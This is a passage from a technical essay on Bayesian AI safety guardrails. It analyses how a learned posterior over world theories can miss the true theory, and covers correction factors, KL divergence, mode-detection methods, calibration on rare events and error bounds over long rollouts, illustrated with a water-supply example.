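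| Spurious theory D | 0.008 | 2.5 | 0.0085 | Accept | 0.9 |
| C missing | 0.000001 | 20,000 | 0.0017 | Accept | 0.001 |

The rule in Proposition 3.3 is much less sensitive to small errors here, because the probability of C would have to be about 20 times too small before A had the larger product of posterior and harm. But the proposition does not guarantee the result in this example, since the true theory does not yet have the highest posterior.

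### A common measure

The ratio in the third column is more useful than the class names or the absolute size of the error. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes to handle small errors with a margin. If the learned probabilities are within some distance of the exact ones, a guardrail can shift its thresholds by that distance. But when C has a learned probability of 0.009, the error is 0.011, which is larger than the cut-off of 0.01, so a guardrail that allowed for errors of that size could never rule out any theory. If it instead allowed for probabilities being 2.2 times too small, it would lower the cut-off to about 0.0045, and C would be back in consideration.

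Bengio and colleagues do not take the following step, but it follows from their proof of Proposition 4.3. Let $\hat h_\tau(x)$ be the learned estimate of the harm that theory $\tau$ predicts for action $x$. Suppose that, for the true theory, the learned posterior is at most $\kappa$ times too small and the learned harm is at most $\lambda$ times too small:

$$P(\tau^* \mid D_t) \le \kappa\, q(\tau^* \mid D_t), \qquad h_{\tau^*}(x) \le \lambda\, \hat h_{\tau^*}(x)$$

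The proof of Proposition 4.3 begins with an inequality that contains only the true theory. Substituting the two assumptions into it gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \;\le\; \frac{P(\tau^* \mid D_t)\, h_{\tau^*}(x)}{\delta P(\tau^*)} \;\le\; \kappa\lambda\, \frac{q(\tau^* \mid D_t)\, \hat h_{\tau^*}(x)}{\delta P(\tau^*)} \;\le\; \kappa\lambda\, \sup_\tau \frac{q(\tau \mid D_t)\, \hat h_\tau(x)}{\delta P(\tau^*)}$$

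If the user multiplies the bound by $\kappa\lambda$, it therefore still holds for a learned posterior at every time and for every action where the two assumptions hold.

In the example, suppose each theory has a prior of one third and $\delta$ is 0.05, so that $1/(\delta P(\tau^*))$ is 60. The exact posterior gives a bound of 60 × 0.018 = 1.08, which is correct but too high to be useful. If the learned probability of C is 0.015, the uncorrected bound is 0.81, which is wrong because the true risk is 0.9. Multiplying by 1.33 restores the correct bound of 1.08. The error in the learned probability therefore makes the numerical bound false, even though it does not change the result of the cut-off rule.

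Only errors about the true theory can break the bound, because the supremum is never smaller than that theory's term. Errors about A and B may make the bound looser. A spurious theory can cause an understatement only by taking probability away from the true one. If it takes a share $s$ and the others shrink in proportion, $\kappa$ is $1/(1-s)$, which is 2.5 for D. To match the missing mode's $\kappa$ of 20,000, a spurious theory would need 99.995 per cent of the probability. This supports a weaker form of Bengio's ranking, in which spurious modes can be dangerous but the worst understatements nearly always come from missing modes.

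The factor $\lambda$ covers errors in the details of a theory (the misplaced peak in the Scientist AI paper), and the essay's third class leaves these errors out. For example, the network might give C its correct posterior of 0.02 but estimate the harm that C predicts at 0.04 instead of 0.9. No mode is missing and $\kappa$ is 1, but $\lambda$ is 22.5 and the guardrail accepts the action. A $\lambda$ measured on typical actions may be far too small for the actions that a planner selects.

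The correction for a cut-off rule is similar. If the exact posterior of the true theory is at least 0.01, the learned posterior is at least $0.01/\kappa$, so lowering the cut-off to that level keeps the theory in consideration. The guardrail also has to multiply the learned harm by $\lambda$. With a $\kappa$ of 1.33, the cut-off becomes 0.0075, and the maximum number of theories that can pass rises from 100 to 133. With a $\kappa$ of 20,000, the cut-off becomes one in two million, and the maximum rises to two million.

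Those two million could again include theories that predict disaster without evidence, such as theory A with a twenty-bit clause saying that the next action will kill everyone. The guardrail would then reject every action. A correction factor is therefore practical for errors in detail but not for missing modes. To deal with missing modes, someone has to find the missing theory and retrain the network, or at least show that no such theory is likely to exist.

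Nobody can observe $\kappa$ or $\lambda$ directly, because both concern the true theory and nobody knows which theory is true. Developers can measure errors on the theories they can examine, but the true theory may not be among them, particularly if it is a missing mode. Any values they use for the two factors are estimates that rest on further assumptions.

### How finely to divide theories

Whether an error counts as a missing mode also depends on what counts as one theory. Suppose C is a family of four variants that differ only in how one valve behaves under high pressure. Each variant has an exact posterior of 0.005, and the network gives almost no probability to the fourth, which is the true one. If the four count as separate theories, this error is a missing mode and $\kappa$ is enormous. If they count as one theory, the same error is an error in detail with a $\kappa$ of 1.33, because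 the network gives C a probability of 0.015 instead of 0.02.

The coarser description is harmless if all four variants predict a similar risk for the proposed action. If they all predict a harm near 0.9, the guardrail still rejects the action based on the three that remain. But suppose the first three variants predict a harm of 0.01 and only the fourth predicts 0.9. The learned harm for C as a whole is then 0.01, $\lambda$ is 90, and the guardrail accepts the action. Merging theories can therefore move an error from $\kappa$ to $\lambda$. For a safety claim, it makes sense to group theories that predict similar harm from the action, so a group that suits one action may not suit another.

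The correction by $\kappa\lambda$ also works for groups. A group that contains the true theory has at least as much posterior probability as the true theory alone, so the first inequality in the derivation still holds. But the denominator must still use the true theory's own prior, and $\lambda$ must compare that theory's harm with the learned harm of the whole group.

Splitting theories too finely causes the opposite problem. With four variants at 0.005 each, none reaches the cut-off of 0.01, and the guardrail accepts the action even with the exact posterior. Proposition 4.5 rules out this cut-off, because each variant also has only a quarter of the family's prior and $\alpha$ has to shrink with it. Bengio and colleagues note that their results for dependent data do not require the theories to be distinct, so the guarantee holds even if the list contains exact duplicates, but the smaller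 $\alpha$ makes the guardrail more cautious.

The same mistake in a simulation can look minor or fundamental, depending on how we view the model. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested a model of a moving cart that was exact except that it left out a wall, and the planner that used it got stuck at the wall in every episode. The model has one detail wrong if we view it as a description of the cart's motion, but it leaves out the true theory if we view it as a choice between a world with a wall and a world without one.

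*Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) explains that if several candidate models are essentially the same, a prior that treats all models alike gives them too much probability. In the water example, ten near-copies of A would together start with ten times the prior of C, although they represent one idea. The paper proposes sharing the prior equally among clusters of interchangeable variables, then dividing each cluster's share among its members.

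Predictive accuracy may not show which way of dividing the theories is right. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Moser and Hofmarcher compared a uniform prior with two priors that account for relations between models. All three predicted about equally well, but they gave widely different probabilities that a given variable belonged in the model. A guardrail with a cut-off depends on probabilities of that kind, so two developers who divided the theories differently could fit the same data equally well and still get opposite verdicts on the same action.

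## Checking for missing modes

Suppose a guardrail approves a change to the settings of a water supply, and a retired engineer objects. She remembers a bypass pipe that isn't on any plan, and if she is right, the change will burst a main. The learned posterior has never produced her theory, for one of two possible reasons that call for different checks. The network may have lost a mode that the exact posterior has, or the theory may have had no prior probability, for example because the system writes its theories in a language that cannot describe pipes missing from the plans.

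Once developers have a missing theory, they can tell whether the network failed to learn it or the system's language or prior excludes it. They write the theory in that language and multiply its prior by its likelihood. If this score is close to the scores of theories that the network often produces, the network has lost a mode, and training on the theory can restore it. If they cannot express the theory, or if its prior is zero, better training will not help, because the exact posterior excludes it too. Finding such theories is difficult when no engineer suggests them.

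### Why a network's own samples are not enough

Drawing many theories from the network and looking for errors can miss modes that the network considers very unlikely. If the network gives a mode a probability of one in a million, the chance that 100,000 samples include it is $1-(1-0.000001)^{100{,}000}$, or about 9.5 per cent.

Summary statistics computed from the same samples do no better. A common one is the effective sample size. Each sampled theory gets a weight $w$, its score divided by its learned probability, and the effective sample size, as a fraction of the $n$ samples, is

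$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals 1 when all the weights are equal. This happens when the learned posterior is exact, but also when it is exact on one part of the space and omits the rest. Xu (2026) demonstrated this in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, using a target made of eight bell-shaped clusters in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced one cluster perfectly had an effective sample size of 0.98 to 1.00 while missing 87 per cent of the probability. Neural networks that had learned two of the eight clusters had values between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78 to 87 per cent.

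*Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) reports a similar failure. On one test distribution, networks trained on a divergence loss alone captured only two wells (regions of high probability), about half of what they should have covered, even though their effective sample size was above 0.97. Comparing the samples with an independently generated reference set revealed the gap. Without such a reference set for theories of the world, developers have to find the missing theories some other way.

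### What the training objective penalises

How readily a network loses modes depends partly on its training objective. Many objectives minimise a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is another name for relative entropy. It comes in two directions, and they treat missing modes very differently. For an exact posterior $p$ and a learned posterior $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

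Suppose two modes have exact probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the network gives the smaller one a probability of one in a million. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is then about 0.105 nats (units of natural logarithm), while the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is about 1.06. The reverse divergence multiplies the error on the lost mode by that mode's learned probability, so it stays near 0.105 even if the network drops the mode completely. The forward divergence multiplies the error by the mode's exact probability, so it grows by 0.23 each time the learned probability falls by another factor of ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the reverse direction "mode seeking" because it penalises a model only where the model places probability.

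The reverse divergence is nevertheless convenient because developers can estimate it from the network's own samples. The forward divergence is an average over the exact posterior, which nobody can sample from. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) argues that the usual objectives may miss smaller modes. It proposes a method that targets the forward divergence and tests it on mixtures of 40, 80 and 120 clusters. Reweighting samples can help approximate that divergence, but only in regions where some samples fall.

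Even an exactly computed forward divergence would reveal little about improbable modes. If the smaller mode had an exact probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, losing it would raise the divergence by only about 0.006 nats. A guardrail with a cut-off of 0.0005 would still require the model to include that mode.

Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025), in *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers*, measured both directions of the divergence for several diffusion samplers, which are networks that turn random noise into samples in many small steps. The target was Manywell, an artificial distribution with many separate peaks, in 64 dimensions. For each sampler, they estimated a lower and an upper bound on the logarithm of the target's total score. The lower bound falls short of the true value by the reverse divergence, and the upper bound exceeds it by the forward divergence.

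The path integral sampler, which trains on its own output, had the best lower bound, 321.9, but the worst upper bound, about 2,026. Kim and colleagues' method had bounds of 320.3 and 336.5. The true value must lie between the best lower and upper bounds, 321.9 and 336.5, so the path integral sampler's reverse divergence was at most about 15 nats, while its forward divergence was at least about 1,690. A comparison based only on the samplers' own output would therefore have ranked it first, even though it fitted the target worst.

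### Training on theories from elsewhere

The remedy is to train the network on theories that it would rarely generate. Generative flow networks allow this because of how they build a theory. The network starts from an empty theory and adds one piece at a time, such as a causal link, until it selects a stop action. Its forward policy, $P_F$, gives the probability of each possible next piece. The same pieces can often be added in several orders, so a backward policy, $P_B$, gives the probability that each piece was added last. This divides a theory's score among the orders that lead to it.

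For a route from the empty theory $s_0$ through partial theories to the finished theory $s_n = \tau$, training aims at a condition known as trajectory balance:

$$\hat Z \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} P_F(s_{i+1} \mid s_i) = P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau) \prod_{i=0}^{n-1} P_B(s_i \mid s_{i+1})$$

The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. If a theory has two links that can be added in either order, the backward policy might give each of the two routes a probability of one half. Each route must then have a probability of half the theory's score divided by $\hat Z$, and together they give the theory its correct probability. If every theory had only one route, this loss would reduce to the simpler one given earlier for generative flow networks.

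The condition must hold for every route, whatever its source. Developers can therefore take a theory from a colleague, a scientific paper or another algorithm, remove its pieces one by one to obtain a route, and train on that route, which is called off-policy training. As long as the training routes cover the whole space and the network is flexible enough to reach zero loss, the exact posterior remains the only solution, so the outside theories do not bias the result.

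Without outside theories, the network may never correct itself. If a route includes six steps that the forward policy each takes with probability one in ten, the network follows that route on average once in a million attempts. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of GFlowNets*, point out that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of unlikely steps. Sampling larger batches from the same policy mostly produces modes that are already known.

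A simple exploratory sampler follows the policy half the time and picks at random the other half. With four options at each step, this raises the probability of a step from 0.1 to 0.175, so the six-step route comes up about once in 35,000 attempts instead of once in a million. But for theories with hundreds of pieces, random choices almost always produce nonsense, so exploration needs better guidance.

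Younis and colleagues trained a community of networks together. A classifier assigns each network its own region of the space, and in one version the networks also send each other samples that belong in the recipient's region. One test was a plant-breeding problem with 20 positions on a wheat genetic map, arranged in ten pairs. The best designs had the desired variant at exactly one position in each pair, so there were $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them. Each method had a total budget of 262 million samples. With 64 networks, the version that exchanged samples found 39 per cent of the best designs. Networks that trained independently found 31 per cent, and networks that averaged their updates found 20 per cent.

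Coordination helped, but the best method still missed three in five of the target designs, even though the budget was enough to list every possible design 250 times. Each position had two possible values, so there were only about a million designs. In another test, with a few isolated modes, no method benefited from more networks, because dividing up the space does not help when the hard part is reaching any mode at all.

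### Searching without the network

Another option is to search for high-scoring theories with an algorithm that does not depend on the learned posterior. Annealing can improve this search when the algorithm is a Markov chain method. It first flattens the distribution so that the chain can cross the gaps between modes, then gradually restores its shape.

Kim and colleagues combined such a search with off-policy training. They first ran many Markov chains to explore the target, then trained the sampler's network alternately on its own samples and on the points the chains had found. In the next round, they gave the search a bonus for reaching unfamiliar points. They measured unfamiliarity by training a separate network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights, since its predictions were poor wherever it had not been trained. They also restarted the sampler's network with fresh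 weights, because they found that early samples otherwise kept too much influence.

This needed 20 million evaluations of the target, compared with 100 million for the path integral sampler. But a search-trained network can fit a larger problem much less well. When the number of dimensions doubled from 64 to 128, the gap between the two bounds, which would be zero for a perfect sampler, rose from 16 to 70.

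Xu used search only to detect missing probability, which takes less computation than repairing the network. The check starts an optimiser from many scattered points, and each run climbs to a nearby peak. It estimates how much probability each peak holds from the peak's height and curvature. It then assigns the network's samples to their nearest peaks and adds up the network's shortfalls in probability. On two targets with 32 peaks each, the average error was about 0.001, using 2.7 per cent of the computation needed to train the sampler. On the target with eight clusters, the error was 0.018 with that same share of computation and 0.0001 with 10.4 per cent.

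One of the networks Xu tested, which was similar to the path integral sampler, found only 1 of 32 peaks and missed 57 per cent of the probability. The check estimated this shortfall to within 0.003. Another network with the same architecture but a different training setting reached all 32 peaks and still misplaced 56 per cent of the probability. The first network had missing modes and the second had large errors in detail, but a single figure for the total shortfall would not distinguish them.

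A search that finds nothing new may still have missed a peak. If one run reaches a given peak with probability $\alpha$, then $R$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-\alpha)^R$. For example, if each run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the peak, 1,024 runs will all miss it about 37 per cent of the time. The same formula applies to the network's own samples, with a different value of $\alpha$. Outside search therefore helps only if it is more likely than the network to reach the theories that the network has lost.

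Xu added a test that checks whether the search ran long enough by comparing the peaks it found with those found in a quarter as many runs. Of 60 trials, 16 passed, and in 15 of those the estimate of the missing probability was accurate to within 0.01. In the other, both searches had probably found the same easy-to-find peaks, since small searches on that target sometimes found only four of the eight clusters and gave an estimate wrong by 0.29.

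The method also failed on a physical system, a cluster of 13 atoms with roughly 1,500 stable arrangements. Five searches with 6,000 runs each found between 413 and 446 of them. At higher temperatures, where several arrangements had substantial probability, 500 runs captured only 3 to 4 per cent of the probability that the longer searches had found. The most probable arrangements were often ones that the optimiser rarely reached. At low temperatures the search was reliable, but there was only one mode to find because a single arrangement had all the probability.

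Missing modes would be harder still to find among theories of the world, because Xu's check uses gradients and curvature, and a theory written as a program has neither. Changing one line can turn a good theory into nonsense, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow towards another good one.

Xu also proves that no method of this kind can certify that nothing is missing. For any finite set of points at which an algorithm evaluates the target, there are two targets that have the same values at all of those points but differ in missing probability by almost 1. The proof does not cover methods that can bound the score of a whole region. Bengio would prefer such a method, a branch-and-bound algorithm that divides the theories into groups, computes an upper bound on the scores in each group, and discards the groups whose bounds are low enough. That would prove that no candidate theory predicts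 harm above the threshold. But two programs with the same opening lines can do completely different things, so the bounds may be too high to discard many groups.

### Searching again before each action

Bengio suggests continuing the search at run time, by sampling or even training further when the system faces a particular decision. He compares this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which refined its network's judgement by searching through possible continuations of the game. A search at run time can concentrate on theories that predict harm from the proposed action, a much narrower target than the whole posterior.

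In the earlier example where the network gave the true theory C a probability of one in a million, C would make up about one in 1,900 samples from the learned posterior conditional on harm. But if the developers produce those samples by simulating outcomes from the full learned posterior and keeping only the harmful ones, they still need about 1.1 million simulations for each appearance of C. A second network could generate harmful theories directly, but it probably wouldn't generate C if it trained on examples from the first network.

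A safer method is to let the second network propose theories and then score each one exactly, using its prior, its likelihood and the harm it predicts. One high-scoring theory is enough to reject the action, even if the learned posterior gives that theory almost no probability. A search that finds no such theory is weaker evidence, so an operator should check how often the same search finds dangerous theories that developers have deliberately removed from the network.

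### Testing the theories that people already have

Dalrymple and colleagues' test for world models at level 2 of their ranking uses human theories, which do not depend on the network or on a search algorithm. Developers translate a human theory into the system's language, compute its score, and compare it with the score of a theory the network already produces. If the human theory's score is a quarter as large, its learned probability should be a quarter as large too. This comparison avoids the intractable sum over all theories. It also allows for bad human theories, which should get little credence because they fit the data poorly.

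Bengio expects human theories to do well under a prior that favours short descriptions, because a system with access to an encyclopaedia of human knowledge can specify a theory by its position in the encyclopaedia instead of writing it out. Specifying a position in a catalogue of a million theories takes about 20 bits. A good explanation that people already know would therefore have a large advantage over an equally good one that nobody has thought of. Bengio argues that if the system considered every human theory, it could have missing modes "only for theories that humans also miss".

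The developers should hold some theories back from training and test the network on those, because a pass on theories it trained on shows only that the training worked. If the network gives roughly the right probability to all 300 of a set of well-supported theories that it never trained on, the developers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of theories of that kind. This figure does not apply to theories that nobody has proposed, which may well be harder to find.

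Published theories are also mostly partial. They cover how pressure bursts pipes, but not the bypass that the retired engineer remembers. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that even perfect physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. The dangerous theory may combine a well-known law with an unrecorded local fact, and a network can pass tests on each law separately and still miss the combination. For a particular site, interviewing the staff may be a better source of test theories than the scientific literature.

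### When the true theory was never a candidate

All the checks so far compare the learned posterior with scores from the exact posterior. The two can agree perfectly and both be wrong if the system's language cannot express the true theory or if the prior assigns that theory zero probability.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* excludes this case by assumption. It requires every causal model in its class to have a positive prior and at least one of them to be correct, meaning that the prior conditional on that model equals the true distribution. The paper defends this assumption on the grounds that its language includes natural language, mathematics and programs of any length, and can therefore express every known scientific model. This defence is reasonable for the ideal system, but a real network produces theories of limited length, and a positive prior can be so small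 that no realistic amount of data would make up for it. The paper also leaves open whether the exact posterior recognises the relevant hazards.

Developers can look for signs that the true theory is missing by comparing predictions with new observations. If something happens to which every plausible candidate assigned almost no probability, the true theory is probably not among them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of a world model to be open to audit or monitoring at run time, which would make this comparison possible. But the comparison can reveal a missing theory only if that theory affects ordinary observations. If the bypass pipe affects the pressure only after a rare change of settings, the records will look normal until the main bursts.

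Critics of provable safety regard this as a fundamental limit. They argue that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a proof would require the system to measure its own uncertainty perfectly. To detect an unfamiliar situation, a system must represent it differently from familiar ones, and nobody can guarantee that it will do so for things that have not yet appeared. For example, the designers of a self-driving car can prepare it for every vehicle now on the road, but not for one that goes on sale next year.

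Other critics doubt that Bayesian methods help in new situations. Suppose every burst main in the records happened in winter. An ensemble (a group of separately trained networks) may learn that summer is safe, and so may most of the networks in a Bayesian posterior if the prior favours the same kinds of networks. Defenders reply that an explicit prior might be easier to inspect and might support stronger theorems, though some concede that these advantages are speculative until there is a concrete algorithm. The critics are right that Bayes' rule adds no knowledge of summer, so the posterior preserves the theory that summer is dangerous only if the prior gave that theory enough weight.

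Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about complexity by saying that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, and that the verifier should take this into account. The guarantee then becomes weaker when the model is less reliable. As a matter of logic this works, but the verifier needs a number for the model's unreliability. For any action,

$$P(\text{harm}) \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{candidates adequate}) + P(\text{candidates inadequate})$$

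where "adequate" means that the candidates include a theory that is accurate about the harm in question. If an expert is 99.9 per cent sure that they are adequate, the overall guarantee cannot be better than one in a thousand, even if the verifier proves a bound of one in a billion for the first term. A posterior over the candidates cannot supply the second term, because its probabilities already add up to one without it. Someone has to estimate it from outside the model, and a credible estimate of one in a million would need a long record of similar models that turned out to be adequate. No such record exists for learned models of the open world.

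Their paper also offers a way to rely less on that estimate. The world model can specify a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier then has to show that the action is safe under all of them. This is a way of handling Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that nobody can put probabilities on. For example, if the model allowed a valve to stick in any position, the proof would cover every theory about why valves stick, including those nobody has thought of. It would not cover the bypass pipe unless the set also allowed for unknown connections, and if the set allows for enough of them, no change of settings will pass.

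Dalrymple and colleagues' other reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world. That is true, but it doesn't support any particular number, and some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A learned model that predicts the pressure throughout a city depends on thousands of facts about pipes and customers, while a pressure-reducing valve at the inlet to a main depends on far fewer, mainly that the valve works and that all the water passes through it. The engineer's bypass could make that second assumption false too, but an inspector who knows what to look for can check.

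## Turning measured error into a safety margin

To handle errors of detail, Bengio proposes in a 2024 essay to measure the network's training error, use it to estimate how wrong the learned probabilities are, and build confidence intervals around them. A guardrail could then act on the pessimistic end of each interval. This works only if the measured error is at least as large as the network's error about the true theory and the particular action under review.

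### From training loss to a correction factor

For a generative flow network, the conversion is simple. The loss for a theory is the squared difference between two logarithms, so if the network's estimate $\hat Z$ is correct, the learned and exact probabilities of that theory differ by a factor of

$$e^{\sqrt{\ell(\tau)}}$$

For example, the loss of 0.08 calculated earlier corresponds to a factor of 1.33. Developers can therefore use training loss to find the understatement factor for any theory they can score. But as the doors example showed, a network that has lost a mode can have zero loss on the theories that remain.

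Developers usually look at the average loss, which can hide large errors. An average of 0.01 could mean that every probability is wrong by about 10 per cent. It could also mean that the network is nearly right except on three theories, each of which has a learned probability of 0.0001 and an exact probability of 0.015. If one of those three is true, the correction factor has to be about 150, far more than the 1.1 based on the average.

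Dalrymple and colleagues suggest estimating the network's error at run time by sampling. This can work if developers compare the sampled theories with their exact scores, but drawing more samples reduces only the sampling noise. If the learned probability of harm is 0.01 and the exact one is 0.05, a million samples would give a 95 per cent interval from about 0.0098 to 0.0102, which excludes the exact probability.

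### Margins for rare harms

Absolute margins cause the same problem for harm thresholds as for posterior cut-offs. Subtracting an error of 0.001 from a threshold of 0.05 leaves 0.049, so the guardrail becomes only slightly stricter. Subtracting it from a threshold of one in a million leaves a negative number, so the guardrail rejects every action. Without the margin, an action with an estimated risk of zero could have a real risk of 0.001, a thousand times the threshold.

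A relative margin, which divides the threshold by a factor, works at any scale. But it is hard to establish that factor for rare harms, because it takes so many trials to observe them. If each independent trial causes harm with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a risk of $p$ or more with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05, which requires

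$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a threshold of 0.05, 59 harm-free trials are enough. For one in a million, the formula gives the three million trials mentioned earlier, which would take nearly six years at one trial a minute. If one of those trials causes harm, the number required rises to about 4.7 million.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles safely. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. "Probably" is accurate, because the confidence is only about 63 per cent. They also warn that the conclusion may fail if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around such vehicles.

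Raising confidence from 95 to 99.9999 per cent would take surprisingly few harm-free trials, about 14 million. However, running more trials cannot establish that they resemble the situations in which people will later use the system.

Checking that an estimate is accurate takes more trials than checking that a risk is low. If the real risk is one in a million, a test that shows it to be below two in a million will typically need about six million trials, about six of which will cause harm. Such a test is acceptable in a simulator but not in a city's water supply.

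### Calibration on rare events

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 10 per cent happen 10 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100,000 actions a 0.15 per cent risk of harm, but 99,900 of them actually have a risk of 0.1 per cent and the other 100 have a risk of 50 per cent. About 150 actions will cause harm, as the model predicts, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it understates the risk of the 100 dangerous actions by a factor of more than 300, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 per cent accepts them all.

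A similar problem arises with forecasts of a quantity such as temperature. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes a forecaster who meets an ordinary definition of calibration but not its counterpart for extreme values. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the safety literature on world models and concluded that it does not establish calibration on rare hazards.

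Weather forecasting provides some evidence, because records fall somewhere every year. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It scored forecasts from 708 starting times in 2022, one to ten days ahead, on heat, cold and wind that broke local records from 1979–2017. The AI models predicted records too rarely, so their scores generally suffered most from missed records, while the physics-based model's scores suffered mainly from false alarms.

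The physics-based model tended to do best on scores that counted only observed extremes, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. One of those scores penalises a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the threshold. For a guardrail, a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, so the model with the better score could be more dangerous.

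These AI models each produced a single forecast, and training on squared error pushes such models towards the average outcome. Models that predict a range of outcomes can do much better. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2022. The AI models did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time when scored against the main reference dataset, even for temperatures far beyond the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer lead times. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) also reports good calibration in the tail for heat extremes.

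Learned models therefore do not always fail on rare events. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that a model could outscore another and still predict too many or too few records overall. A safety margin depends on that remaining error, even when the model is the better of the two.

### How small errors accumulate

The bound $(1-\epsilon)^n$ from Dalrymple and colleagues shows how quickly a model error of at most $\epsilon$ per step builds up. Over 10,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 0.99 if $\epsilon$ is one in a million, but only about 0.37 if $\epsilon$ is one in ten thousand. Keeping the total risk to one in a million would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in ten billion, and checking that directly would take about 30 billion error-free trials.

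The formula also requires $\epsilon$ to hold at each step given that the model has been right so far. Suppose every run of 10,000 steps contains exactly one error, which is equally likely to occur at any step. The error rate at each step is one in 10,000, but the probability of an error-free run is zero instead of the 0.37 given by the formula.

For costs that build up over time, reinforcement learning has a standard result called the simulation lemma. It compares the total cost of a policy in the real world, $C$, with its total cost in the model, $\hat C$. Suppose each of $H$ steps costs between 0 and 1 and the model has the costs right. Let $\epsilon$ now be the largest amount by which the model can misjudge the probability of any event one step ahead, in any situation. Then

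$$|C - \hat C| \;\le\; \epsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because the error in the predicted probabilities can grow by up to $\epsilon$ at each step, reaching as much as $t\epsilon$ after $t$ steps. Adding these errors over all the steps gives the formula. The more common version uses a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later steps count for less. Its bound is $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the horizon.

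Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this overestimates the drift, because a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1. They track how much the real and predicted distributions still overlap, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$, the same form as the bound by Dalrymple and colleagues. The result is

$$|C - \hat C| \;\le\; H - \frac{1-(1-\epsilon)^H}{\epsilon}$$

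For example, suppose a learned model predicts that an intact water main will stay intact, but a real one bursts with probability 0.001 each hour and then stays broken. Each hour with a broken main adds 1 to the total loss, which the model predicts will be zero.

| Hours | Original lemma | Tighter bound | Real expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.95 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 368 | 368 |
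| 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

The original lemma becomes useless at 10,000 hours, because its bound of 49,995 broken hours exceeds the total. The tighter bound equals the actual loss in every row, and Lobel and Parr use a similar example to prove that no better bound is possible under the same assumptions. An error of 0.001 an hour can leave the main broken for more than a third of the first 1,000 hours.

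Both bounds use the largest error across all situations, which nobody can measure by testing only a sample. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound that uses the average error on the training data, but it adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the error over the situations that the new policy reaches in the model. That is the right average for a safety claim, but developers can measure it only if they know what would really happen in those situations.

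### Measured errors over long rollouts

A learned world model usually predicts several steps ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, which is called a rollout. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured how the errors of one such model grow. The model predicts the movements of a four-legged robot 50 times a second. The spread between the predictions of its five output layers serves as a measure of uncertainty.

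Singh compared this spread with the actual errors on 20 separate trajectories. If the spread were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, about 68 per cent of outcomes would fall within it. At 100 steps, or two seconds, only 4.6 per cent did. To cover 68 per cent, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368 steps. A correction measured one step ahead would therefore be nearly five times too small at 100 steps. Predictions with larger spreads still tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps.

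Singh then fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon on nine recorded episodes and tested them on the tenth. This brought coverage within ten percentage points of the 68 per cent target at all six horizons. But at 100 steps, two standard deviations covered only 84 per cent of outcomes instead of 95, so large errors were about three times as common as the corrected model predicted. A margin that fits typical errors can still be too small for the rare large ones, which are the most likely to cause harm.

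Measuring error only one step ahead can also favour a model that is less accurate over many steps. Singh trained some networks to predict each step from the true previous state and others on their own rollouts. The first group's errors were about 10 per cent smaller at one step, but twice as large at 100 steps and five times as large at 368.

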